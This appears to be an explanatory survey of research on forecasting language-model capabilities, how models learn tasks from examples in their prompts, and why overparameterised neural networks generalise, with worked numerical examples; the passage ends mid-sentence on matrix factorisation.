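*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) bases its forecasts on a known mechanism instead of past scores. In 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their seed, the appearance of a previous-token head predicted when the model would start copying repeated text, typically 975 steps ahead, or about 15 per cent of training. In another artificial language, where previous-token heads were useful for a different reason, the same signal gave a false alarm in all ten runs that could not learn to copy, so Howe had to combine it with a second signal. The evidence comes from one author and covers only very small models and an ability whose mechanism researchers already understood.

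### What developers can forecast now

Developers can forecast a large model's loss well if they use a similar training recipe for the small and large models, tune the small models carefully and don't extend the loss curve too far. They can forecast average scores fairly well. Hu's team and the team of Schaeffer and Schoelkopf both note that averages over many tests follow smoother trends than single tests do.

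Researchers can also estimate the best score that developers are likely to reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected results for thousands of post-trained models and drew a curve intended to lie above 98 per cent of them at each level of compute. On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models below the curve was within two percentage points of that target. On hard mathematics problems, later models kept exceeding the curve because developers were getting more out of the same compute. The team tested the curves only at levels of compute that the earlier models had covered, so the tests show how stable scores are over time, not how a much larger model will perform.

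*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites research that found emergent abilities harder to predict than others, though not impossible. How far ahead an ability can be predicted depends largely on whether smaller models can already do the task to some extent. Snell and colleagues mention that OpenAI predicted scores for such tasks from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. When the smaller models performed at or near chance, Snell and colleagues' own forecasts extended only to models trained with at most about four times the compute.

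## How does a model learn a task from examples in its prompt?

In their forecasts, Snell and colleagues treat the few examples in an ordinary prompt as a very small amount of training, although, unlike training, the examples don't change the model's parameters. What the model learns from them exists only in the vectors it computes while reading the prompt, and has no effect on the next conversation.

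OpenAI tested this ability in GPT-3 with puzzles that the training text was unlikely to contain. In one of them, the researchers put a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of a word, and the model had to restore the word. A line of the prompt might read "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n = succession". After as many as 100 such lines came a new garbled word and an equals sign. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* gives these scores for the largest model:

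| Puzzle | Instruction only | One example | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the inserted symbols | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Undo a rotation of the letters ("lyinevitab" for "inevitably") | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Restore a word spelled backwards | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Larger models generally gained more from the examples than smaller ones. The last row shows that examples don't help with everything. GPT-3 receives text as tokens, which average about 0.7 words each, so it has to work out which letters they contain before it can rearrange the letters.

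OpenAI's researchers took these results as a sign that the model learns such puzzles from the prompt, but wrote that it was unclear how often this happens. The ability to translate must come from pretraining, and a few translated sentences in the prompt can only show the model that someone wants a translation. The same may be partly true of the puzzles. On the puzzle with inserted symbols, the first example raised the score by 37 points and the other 99 by only 22. One example can hardly teach a model how to delete symbols, so the first gain probably came largely from showing the model what the puzzle was.

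### Random labels and reversed labels

Researchers can put wrong answers in a prompt to test whether a model is recognising a familiar task or learning a new one. A prompt might contain 16 film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by a new review for the model to label. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in prompts like this with random ones. They tested six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on up to 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions. For nearly all the models, random labels lowered the score by no more than 5 points, and most of the benefit of having examples remained.

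Other features of the examples mattered more. When the team replaced the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label from the text. Using more than about eight examples made little further difference. These results suggest that the models were recognising a task they could already do, such as telling a good review from a bad one, and that the examples indicated the kind of text and the possible answers.

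But random labels are a poor test of whether a model can learn from labels, because there is no rule to learn. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), a team at Google reversed the labels instead, so that positive reviews in the prompt were labelled "negative" and negative ones "positive". A model that follows these examples will get new reviews wrong by the usual standard. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned OpenAI model, fell from 90.3 to 22.5 per cent, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, which shows that it had mostly adopted the reversed rule. The accuracy of the original GPT-3 models fell only to about 50 per cent, even at 175 billion parameters. This helps to reconcile the two studies, since GPT-3 was also the largest model that Min's team tested.

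The Google researchers then used labels with no relevant meaning, such as "foo" for negative and "bar" for positive. Small models did much worse than with the ordinary labels, while large models did only slightly worse. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters did no better than chance with such labels, but the 540-billion-parameter model did well.

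Instruction tuning made PaLM better at learning what "foo" and "bar" stood for, by 9.6 points in the smallest version, but less likely to follow reversed labels. With all labels reversed, ordinary PaLM followed them often enough to score as low as 31 per cent, while the tuned versions never scored below chance. Other model families can learn from labels too. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that LLaMa and Falcon models usually do significantly worse when the labels are reversed, which would not happen if they ignored the labels.

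### The prompt as evidence about a hidden task

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) argues that training on ordinary text produces a model that can use examples because most documents keep to one subject and form. A model predicts the later words of a document better if it infers from the earlier ones what sort of document it is. Short biographies, for example, often give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. If a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian and ends with "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish".

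Xie's team describe this as Bayesian inference, in which a reasoner starts with a probability for each hypothesis and updates it as evidence comes in. Here the hypotheses are tasks, and the prompt is the evidence:

p(y | prompt) = Σ p(y | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

The sum runs over all tasks. The first factor is the probability of the answer *y* if the prompt is about a particular task, and the second is the probability that the prompt is about that task. The model's prediction is therefore an average over tasks, weighted by each task's probability.

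Suppose there are only two tasks, giving a person's nationality and giving an occupation, and that their probabilities before any examples are 0.1 and 0.9. Each example in the prompt is ten times as likely under the nationality task. After "Marie Curie was", that task gives "Polish" a probability of 0.6, and the occupation task gives it 0. The prediction then changes like this:

| Examples in the prompt | Probability of the nationality task | Probability of "Polish" |
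|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.59 |

The prediction improves although nothing about either task has changed, just as a language model improves with fixed parameters.

A list of examples differs from ordinary text, in which a biography would rarely go straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that, for an idealised source of text, the prediction still becomes as accurate as possible as examples are added, provided that each example gives more evidence about the task than the unnatural joins take away. They also prove that longer examples reduce the error, because the inputs are evidence as well as the answers. This fits Min's results, since sixteen film reviews make it clear that the task is about film reviews even if half the labels are wrong.

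The proof assumes that the model has learned the distribution of its training text perfectly and that the task in the prompt is one of those that generated the text. It therefore shows how a model could recognise a known task, but not how it could learn a rule that was absent from its training. Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial documents, each generated from a hidden concept. The networks learned from examples in the prompt, and larger networks did so better than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss. The theory can't explain this difference because it covers only the distribution of the text, not the network that learns it.

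There is also evidence that large language models are not exact Bayesian reasoners. If the order of the examples carries no information, a Bayesian reasoner has to satisfy the martingale property, which means that if it generates further examples from its own predictions and adds them to the prompt, its predictions should stay the same on average, because it has received no new information. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models in statistics, describes a study from the same year in which language models violated this property. The violation may not count against every Bayesian account, because in Xie's theory the examples in a prompt depend on one another, and the networks in those experiments were also sensitive to the order of the examples.

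### One step of gradient descent inside a prompt

The Bayesian formula defines an answer but doesn't give a practical way to compute it, and no network could go through every possible task one by one. Several groups therefore asked whether a transformer could run a learning algorithm on the examples as it processes them. They mostly studied linear regression, where each example pairs a vector *x* with a number *y*, and *y* = *w*·*x* for some unknown vector *w*. The model gets *n* examples and has to predict *y* for a new vector, *x*_q.

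One way to find *w* is gradient descent. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, start from the usual squared-error loss:

L(w) = (1/2n) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Its gradient is (1/n) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ. At *w* = 0 this equals −(1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ, so one step against the gradient with learning rate η gives

w = (η/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ

and the prediction for the new vector is

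w·x_q = (η/n) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x_q)

This expression has almost the same form as attention. Each term multiplies a value, yᵢ, by the dot product of a key, xᵢ, with a query, x_q. Ordinary attention first turns the dot products into weights that add up to 1. A *linear* attention head skips that step, so it can compute the whole expression at once. The result is the prediction a regression model would make after one step of training, and no parameter of the transformer has changed.

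For example, the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) follow the rule *y* = 2*x*. With a learning rate of 0.4, gradient descent gives *w* = 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2, so it predicts 2 × 3 = 6 for a new input of 3. Linear attention multiplies the query, 3, by the keys, 1 and 2, to get 3 and 6. It multiplies these by the values, 2 and 4, adds the results to get 6 + 24 = 30, and scales the total by 0.2, which also gives 6.

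The learning rate in this example suits these particular numbers. If the second pair were (3, 6), which follows the same rule, one step would give *w* = 4 and a prediction of 12. Least squares, the standard exact method, gives *w* = 2 in both cases. A network can get closer to the least-squares answer by using more layers to take more steps, and training can find the learning rate that works best on average.

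To test whether training makes attention do this, and not just whether it can, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on a stream of random regression problems with ten examples each. The trained layer reached the same loss as one step of gradient descent and made almost identical predictions. A blend of the trained parameters and the ones the team had worked out by hand performed just as well. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent, because between steps they also corrected for the shape of the loss.

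In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) proved that a transformer with ordinary attention can carry out steps of gradient descent and of ridge regression, a version of least squares that favours small values of *w*. They then trained a 16-layer transformer on noiseless problems with eight unknowns. Its predictions were much closer to those of least squares than to those of one step of gradient descent. Smaller networks behaved like other, less exact methods. The team could also recover *w* from the activity of the later layers, which is preliminary evidence that the network was computing it.

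The one-step formula is a weak method. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) uses it, with a learning rate of 1, as a simple baseline and treats least squares as the best possible result. The experiments therefore give stronger support to the claim that transformers can learn to run a regression algorithm on the examples in a prompt than to the narrower claim that this algorithm is gradient descent.

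### Does this happen in language models?

In these experiments, every training sequence was a list of examples in the same format as the test. Language models learn from books and web pages, which contain few such lists. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that results from one kind of training are weak evidence about the other. They distinguish the hypothesis that some transformer can carry out gradient descent on its prompt from the hypothesis that any transformer trained on ordinary text does so. The regression studies prove only the first.

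Shen and colleagues also compare the hand-built parameters with real ones. In the construction by von Oswald's team, more than 99.99 per cent of the numbers that produce queries and keys would be zero in a model the size of LLaMa-7B, whereas the real model has far fewer values near zero. This objection is weaker than it seems, because von Oswald and colleagues point out that only certain products of their matrices have to match, so many different sets of parameters can perform the same computation. A stronger objection is that the formula divides by the number of examples, and it is unclear how a model with fixed parameters would adjust for prompts of different lengths.

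The strongest argument from Shen's team is that batch gradient descent averages over all the examples, so shuffling them changes nothing, whereas a language model reads from left to right and shuffling the examples in its prompt can change its answers considerably. The team confirmed this effect on LLaMa-7B by testing ten orderings of eight news stories in a topic classification task. The argument rules out batch gradient descent but not methods that take one example at a time, which do depend on order. The team also found that training LLaMa-7B on a set of examples changed its predictions in different ways from putting the same examples in its prompt. They conclude that the equivalence between learning from a prompt and gradient descent "remains an open hypothesis". Von Oswald and colleagues also expected their own findings to explain only a limited part of the process.

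### Which training data produce the ability

Neither theory explains why training should favour a model that uses its prompt over one that memorises answers. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, designed an experiment where both strategies work. They trained transformers on sequences of eight images of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and the network had to label a ninth. The images showed about 1,600 characters from many alphabets, and each character kept the same label throughout training. A network could therefore memorise the labels, or find a matching character earlier in the sequence and copy its label.

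To see which strategy a network had learned, the team showed it two new characters with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random, so memorised labels could not help. Networks passed this test only if their training data had two properties. Characters had to come in clusters, so that the one to be labelled had often appeared several times just before, and there had to be many different characters, so that each was rare overall. Networks relied more on memory when trained on 100 characters and more on the sequence when trained on 1,600.

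Language has both properties. The name "Dursley" is rare but occurs again and again in a few books. Word frequencies are also very uneven, with the *k*th most common word occurring about 1/*k* as often as the most common one. When Chan's team gave their characters this distribution, the networks memorised the labels of the common characters and could still learn new characters from the sequence. When all the characters were equally common, the networks did only one or the other.

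The architecture also mattered, as recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a summary forward, never did better than chance on the new characters. The researchers had matched them to the transformers in depth and number of parameters and tried many settings. Yet in Xie's experiments on artificial documents, a type of recurrent network called an LSTM did learn from examples in the prompt. The difference may come from the task. A running summary is enough to keep track of the kind of document being read, but finding a matching image among several requires looking back at each of them, as attention does.

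### How many tasks does a model need to see?

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested when a model goes beyond the tasks in its training data. They trained transformers on noisy regression problems, drawing the hidden vector *w* from a fixed list whose length they varied. A model minimises the training loss by applying the Bayesian formula to that list, weighting each listed *w* by how well it fits the examples.

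The formula works badly on a new task. Suppose *w* is a single number and the list contains only 1 and 4. Given the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the formula selects 1 because it fits better than 4. For an input of 3, it then predicts 3 instead of 6. Ridge regression allows any value of *w* but gives more weight to small ones. At the team's noise level, it predicts 5.7.

With up to about 64 tasks on the list, the transformers behaved like the Bayesian formula and did poorly on tasks not on the list. With more tasks, they began to depart from the formula. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more training data for each task brought the network's predictions closer to those based on the list. Above it, more data brought them closer to ridge regression, and the network solved new tasks almost as well as possible. Its loss on the training tasks was slightly higher than it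 would have been if its predictions had been based on the list.

Larger networks needed more tasks before they generalised, presumably because they could store more of them. Weight decay, which keeps shrinking the parameters slightly during training, lowered the number of tasks needed. Raventós and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference over the training tasks can't fully explain how models learn from a prompt.

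### Learning from the prompt can disappear

Chan's team had stopped training after 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with characters and continued most runs for 50 million steps. They used only clustered sequences, so a network could always find the answer in the sequence. The networks learned to do this, then slowly lost the ability as they came to rely on memorised labels, even though the training loss fell throughout.

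This is the reverse of grokking, in which memorising comes first. Making the network deeper had no consistent effect. Using more characters slowed the loss of the ability, and making some characters much more common than others delayed it. Penalising large parameters seemed to prevent the loss, though each experiment used only two seeds.

It is uncertain whether language models lose the ability in this way. The model in this experiment could memorise the labels instead of reading them from the prompt, because each character's label never changed. In ordinary text, much of what a model has to predict is new, such as the names in a novel it has never seen, so it can't memorise that in advance.

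*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) offers one explanation for both the threshold and the disappearance. It describes a network as a mixture of a memorising predictor, which covers only the training tasks, and a general predictor, which covers the whole family they came from. Each predictor's share depends on how well it fits the data seen so far and how complex it is. The general predictor is simpler, so it can have the larger share early in training. The memorising predictor fits the training data better and overtakes it if training lasts long enough. More training tasks make the memorising predictor more complex, and the time it needs to overtake the general one grows faster than the number of tasks.

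### A vector that represents the task

If a model works out the task from its examples, researchers should be able to find a representation of that task inside the network. Hendel, Geva and Globerson found one in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023). They gave a model several examples of a task and copied the vector that one of its middle layers produced at the end of the prompt, which they called a *task vector*. They then inserted this vector while the model was processing a new question without examples, and the model often answered as if it had seen them.

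In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2024), Todd and colleagues traced such a vector to a small number of attention heads. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task, such as finding the opposite of a word, and added the averages together. Putting this sum into the network during an unrelated prompt could make it perform the task there too. The task-summary heads in Yin and Steinhardt's experiments are of this kind.

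*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for something similar in larger models, using a less mechanical task. The models read a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and had to supply the word. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 got 74.6 per cent right after one example and 88.0 per cent after 24, and more examples added little.

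The team recorded the vector at the end of the prompt in every layer, for many different descriptions. In the first half of the network, these vectors changed greatly from layer to layer. From about the middle onwards, they varied along much the same set of directions in every layer. As the number of examples in the prompt grew to 24, the pattern of similarities between concepts along these directions depended less on which examples were used. To test whether the model uses this information, Xu and colleagues corrupted part of the prompt and then restored only the component of the vector along those directions. They also removed that component from the vector when the prompt was intact. They conclude that this component is central to producing the answer. Attention heads in the early and middle layers build it from the examples, and later layers use it.

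### Rival theories or different questions?

The Bayesian and algorithmic theories can both be true of the same network. For example, a transformer can run ridge regression, whose answer is exactly the Bayesian average when the possible values of *w* follow a bell curve. The algorithmic theory then describes the steps the network takes to reach the answer that the examples justify under the Bayesian theory. The work on task vectors shows where the network stores the result, and the experiments on training data show when gradient descent will produce a network that works this way.

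The theories do compete where they predict different answers. Raventós and colleagues could reject inference over only the training tasks because, for regression, they could calculate what it would predict. Shen and colleagues could reject batch gradient descent because its result doesn't depend on the order of the examples. In both cases, the evidence ruled out a precise version of a theory but not a looser one.

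The contrast between recognising and learning a task also becomes less sharp. A model limited to a short list of tasks can only recognise one of them. If its range covers every possible *w*, picking out the right one from a few examples is both recognition and learning. The range of possible tasks therefore matters more than whether the model's method counts as Bayesian. Researchers can write that range down for regression, but nobody knows how to do so for a language model. They can therefore use the Bayesian formula to explain why a prompt worked, but can seldom use it to predict which new tasks a language model can learn from a prompt.

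## Why do networks that could memorise their data generalise instead?

In the regression experiments by Raventós and colleagues, transformers memorised a small set of tasks but learned a general method from a large one. Both outcomes are also possible in ordinary training, because a network with more parameters than training examples can usually bring its training loss close to zero just by storing the answers.

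### Real labels and random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed how easily networks can memorise. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. They then replaced every label with a random one, so that nothing in a picture helped to predict its label, and trained the same networks again with the same settings.

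| Network | Parameters | Real labels: training accuracy | Real labels: new images | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 100% | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 100% | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| One hidden layer | 1.21 million | 100% | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

Random labels made training only slightly slower. A larger network learned 95.2 per cent of about a million random labels for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. When only some CIFAR-10 labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, but their accuracy on new images fell steadily as the share of random labels rose.

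The architecture and training procedure were the same in both experiments, but one network got 86 per cent of new images right and the other got 10 per cent. An explanation of why networks generalise therefore has to involve the data as well.

Classical learning theory explains little about why these networks generalise. It limits the gap between a model's error on training data and its error on new data by measuring capacity, which is roughly how well the architecture can fit arbitrary labels. These networks can fit arbitrary labels almost perfectly, so the theory allows any error on new data up to 100 per cent. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that the networks' success doesn't contradict the theory, because the theory gives no guarantee for such models but doesn't predict that they will fail either.

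Developers also use regularisers, techniques meant to discourage memorising, commonly weight decay and training on randomly cropped copies of the images. Without these two, the Inception network's accuracy on new images fell from 89.1 to 85.8 per cent. Regularisers therefore help, but they aren't the main reason the network generalises.

### Double descent

Statisticians traditionally looked for a model of intermediate size, because a very small one misses real patterns and a very large one fits noise. In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew attention to a different pattern, called *double descent*. As a model grows, its error on new data falls and then rises, peaking at about the size where the model can just fit every training example. Beyond that size the error falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

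Even a tiny linear model can show the peak. Suppose the true rule is *y* = *x* and there are two training examples. The recorded value at *x* = 1 is correct, but at *x* = 1.1 a measurement error changed it from 1.1 to 1.2. Three models then predict *y* at *x* = 2, where the right answer is 2. The third model has an extra input *r*, a meaningless number that is +1 for the first example, −1 for the second, and either +1 or −1 for a new example.

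| Model | Fitted values | Prediction at *x* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *y* = *ax* | *a* = 1.05 | 2.1 |
| *y* = *ax* + *b* | *a* = 2, *b* = −1 | 3.0 |
| *y* = *ax* + *b* + *cr* | *a* = 0.55, *b* = 0.52, *c* = −0.07 | 1.55 or 1.70 |

The model with one parameter can't fit both examples, so the measuring error has little effect on it. With two parameters, only one exact fit exists, and its slope is doubled because of an error of 0.1. With three parameters, there are infinitely many exact fits, and the table shows the one with the smallest sum of squared parameters, 0.58, compared with 5 for the two-parameter model. The extra parameter improves the prediction, although its input is useless, because it allows a fit with smaller parameters.

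*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) traces double descent back to at least 1989 and reproduces it with both a linear model and a modern image network. Part of the effect may come from how researchers count parameters. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite 2023 work that found the ordinary U-shaped curve for several older methods when the researchers counted only the parameters effectively in use. That work did not cover deep networks.

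### A flexible model with a preference

Wilson argues that none of this requires a new theory of generalisation. A model flexible enough to fit anything can still generalise if training favours the simple solutions among those that fit the data. Wilson calls this preference a soft inductive bias, as opposed to a hard one, which rules some solutions out.

One example is a polynomial with many terms, fitted by minimising

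misfit to the data + Σ γʲwⱼ²

where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ and γ is greater than 1. If γ = 2, a coefficient on x¹⁰ costs 512 times as much as the same coefficient on *x*. When the data lie on a straight line, the best solution is therefore a straight line, even if the polynomial has 150 terms. When the data are pure noise, the same polynomial can use its higher terms to fit them. Wilson also compared a 15th-order polynomial of this kind with a quadratic and with a 15th-order polynomial without the penalty. On three problems, and for every amount of data, the penalised one did as well as the best of the others or better.

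This shows that a model can fit noise and still generalise well, and that both also happen outside neural networks. But Wilson built the preference for low-order terms into the polynomial by hand. For a neural network, one has to show that the solutions it learns are simple in a way that helps on new data.

### From a short description to a guarantee

One such sense is the length of a description. Let *K* be the number of bits needed to describe the trained network in a code chosen before anyone sees the data, *n* the number of training examples, and δ the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

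true error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The true error is the share of mistakes on new examples from the same source. The proof is short:

1. Take one network fixed in advance. By a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its true error exceeds its training error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²).
2. Training picks a network after seeing the data, so the guarantee has to hold for all possible networks at once. Give each network with a *K*-bit description a share δ/2ᴷ of the total risk. If no description is the beginning of another, these shares add up to at most δ.
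3. Set e^(−2nε²) equal to δ/2ᴷ and solve for ε. The result is the square root in the formula.

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the formula guarantees that a network with a 1,000-bit description has a true error no more than 8 percentage points above its training error. The limit rises to 26 points for 10,000 bits, and above about 144,000 bits the formula guarantees nothing. Random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes contain about 166,000 bits of information, and a network that reproduces them all can't have a shorter description. The formula therefore distinguishes between Zhang's two experiments, while a measure of the architecture's capacity could not.

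Listing the 1.65 million parameters of the Inception network at 32 bits each would take 53 million bits, far too many. But a network with many parameters can have a short description, just as a short program can print a million digits of π. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, found such descriptions by fixing random starting parameters and letting training adjust only a small set of numbers, each of which shifts many parameters in a fixed random pattern. They then rounded these numbers to a few levels and compressed them. Anyone with the random seed can rebuild the network from the compressed numbers. The description of a network trained on handwritten digits took 380 bytes, about as much as 60 words of English.

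### How tight are the guarantees?

Lotfi and colleagues used a refined version of the formula and obtained these limits on the true error, each with 95 per cent confidence:

| Images | Error from guessing | Guaranteed maximum error |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 90% | 11.6% |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 90% | 32.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 94.6% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 93.5% |

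All these figures are better than guessing, which earlier theory could not guarantee for such networks. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) had given the first such result for ImageNet. But the limits are loose. Zhang's best network got about 11 per cent of new CIFAR-10 images wrong, far below the limit of 58.2 per cent.

Wilson cites a much better CIFAR-10 figure, 16.6 per cent, from Lotfi and colleagues. They got it by training a network on part of the data, then describing the final network by how it differed from that one. This description leaves out the first stage of training, where nearly all the learning happens. Lotfi and colleagues write that such a figure explains little more than a test on held-out images would, so 58.2 per cent is the relevant figure here.

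The guarantees change in the right direction when the data change. Convolutional networks, whose architecture suits images, had shorter descriptions than plain networks with the same number of parameters. When the team scrambled the pixel positions, the convolutional networks lost both this advantage and their better performance. With random labels, the guaranteed maximum error was always 100 per cent. However, the guarantees were better for smaller networks, even though larger ones tend to do better in practice.

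Language models need a modified argument because the words in a document depend on one another. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) counts whole documents as examples and gives the first useful limits, for models with up to about 800 million parameters. According to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), those limits hold only for models compressed so heavily that they write ungrammatical text. The later paper counts tokens instead and extends the limits to models with up to 70 billion parameters.

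Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) also count data in tokens in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*. A language model trained with the best use of its compute sees about 20 tokens per parameter. It therefore has more tokens than parameters, which makes the original puzzle less acute, but it still has hundreds of times more parameters than documents. In a typical case, their formula shows that the true loss exceeds the training loss by at most 1.8. For comparison, the training loss is about 2, and guessing at random among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 11. The limit gets tighter as models grow. But it applies to new tokens drawn to follow passages in the training data, so it doesn't directly limit the loss on new documents.

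### Why should simple solutions be right?

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that simplicity alone does not explain why a model generalises. The length of a function's description depends on the code used, and any function has a short description in some code. Having few parameters does not explain generalisation either. The functions sin(*ax*) have only one parameter, yet they can separate arbitrarily large sets of points into any two groups with a suitable choice of *a*.

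This objection doesn't refute the formula above, which holds for any code chosen in advance. But its guarantee is useful only if some network both fits the data and has a short description in that code, and no theorem shows that real data will allow this. Lotfi and colleagues attribute the existence of such networks to the large amount of structure in real data. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the explanation is incomplete without a reason why data have this property, and consider several that might apply, including the way people collect and label data.

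Wilson argues that networks generalise because both neural networks and real-world data tend towards short descriptions. If so, generalisation depends on a match between the network and the data, and we still need to explain why the data allow simple solutions and why training finds one. Researchers have looked for the second explanation in both gradient descent and the network's architecture.

### Where gradient descent ends up

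When many solutions fit the data equally well, gradient descent tends to end at a particular kind. This tendency is called *implicit bias* because the loss has no term for it. The clearest case is a linear model.

Suppose the model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has inputs 1 and 2 and the correct value 5. Any parameters with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit perfectly, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). For a new example with inputs 1 and 0, these three solutions predict 5, 3 and 1.

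The gradient of the squared error is (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) times the vector (1, 2). Only the factor changes during training, so every step moves the parameters along the same line. Starting from (0, 0), they can only reach points of the form (*t*, 2*t*), and the error is zero at (1, 2). This solution has the smallest sum of squares of all the solutions, 5, compared with 10 for (3, 1) and 25 for (5, 0). Gradient descent finds it even though the loss does not penalise large parameters.

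The same holds for linear models with any number of parameters, as long as training starts at zero. If it started at (4, −2) instead, it would end at (5, 0). If the true rule is *y* = 5x₁, the solution with the smallest parameters is wrong. Implicit bias explains which solution training reaches, but whether that solution generalises depends on the data.

Deep networks are harder to analyse. Many researchers suspected that the noise from computing each gradient on a small batch of examples steers training towards good solutions. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Johannsen, 2026) reports a small set of experiments in which generalisation differed by 1.61 percentage points between small and large batches. Lotfi and colleagues removed the noise by computing each gradient on all the data, and their guarantees hardly changed, going from 74.7 to 75.3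 per cent for one network on CIFAR-10 and from 11.6 to 11.2 per cent on handwritten digits. Batch noise may help, but it can't be the main reason that networks generalise.

In *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, Litman and Guo (2026) study gradient descent in networks whose internal features change during training. They treat the errors on all the training examples as one vector. Training reduces this vector in some directions and leaves it unchanged in others, and they prove that the unchanged part has no effect on any prediction for new inputs. For squared-error loss, they also prove that the total change in the predictions for new inputs is an exact linear function of the total change in the predictions for the training examples.

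A further result is that over a training run of length *T*, a real pattern moves the predictions in proportion to *T*, while batch noise moves them only in proportion to √T. Showing that label noise also has a small effect requires the extra assumption that replacing a few training examples would change the gradients very little.

These results describe how training on some examples affects others, but they don't guarantee a low error on new data. Researchers can calculate the linear function only from the actual training run, and its predictions could be right or wrong. The first result also covers only errors that remain after training, so it can't explain why a network that has fitted every noisy label still does well.

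### Networks found by guessing

In 2023, Chiang and colleagues published a test of whether networks need gradient descent to generalise. They drew random parameters repeatedly until a network fit its training data, a method called guess and check. According to *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025), Chiang's team reported that these networks generalised about as well as trained ones. Such a result would mean that far more of the parameter settings that fit the data generalise than do not.

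A neuron with two inputs shows how this could happen. Let each input be 0 or 1, and let the output be 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero and 0 otherwise. If w₁, w₂ and b can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. Twelve of them always output 0 and four always output 1. Each of the other eleven computes a different function.

Now suppose the training data show an output of 0 for the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Thirteen settings fit these data. Twelve always output 0, and the other computes the logical function AND, so it outputs 1 for (1, 1). A fitting setting picked at random will therefore output 0 for (1, 1) with probability 12/13. This preference for the simplest function comes entirely from the architecture and the range of the parameters. As with gradient descent, it helps only if the simplest function is the right one.

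Valle-Pérez and colleagues gave early evidence in 2019 that real networks map parameters to functions in a similarly uneven way (recounted in *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang, 2026). Mingard and colleagues then treated gradient descent as roughly sampling from the functions that fit the data. In 2025 they attributed generalisation to a bias towards functions with short descriptions.

But the evidence from guessing is mixed. According to Alexander and colleagues, Peleg and Hein identified problems in the design of Chiang's experiments. In Peleg and Hein's own tests, guessing did worse than gradient descent, especially for wide networks. Alexander and colleagues then proved that both outcomes are possible in a simpler setting called matrix factorisation, where a model multiplies several matrices of parameters together to reconstruct a table of numbers from a few measurements. Every row of the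 table combines the same few patterns.

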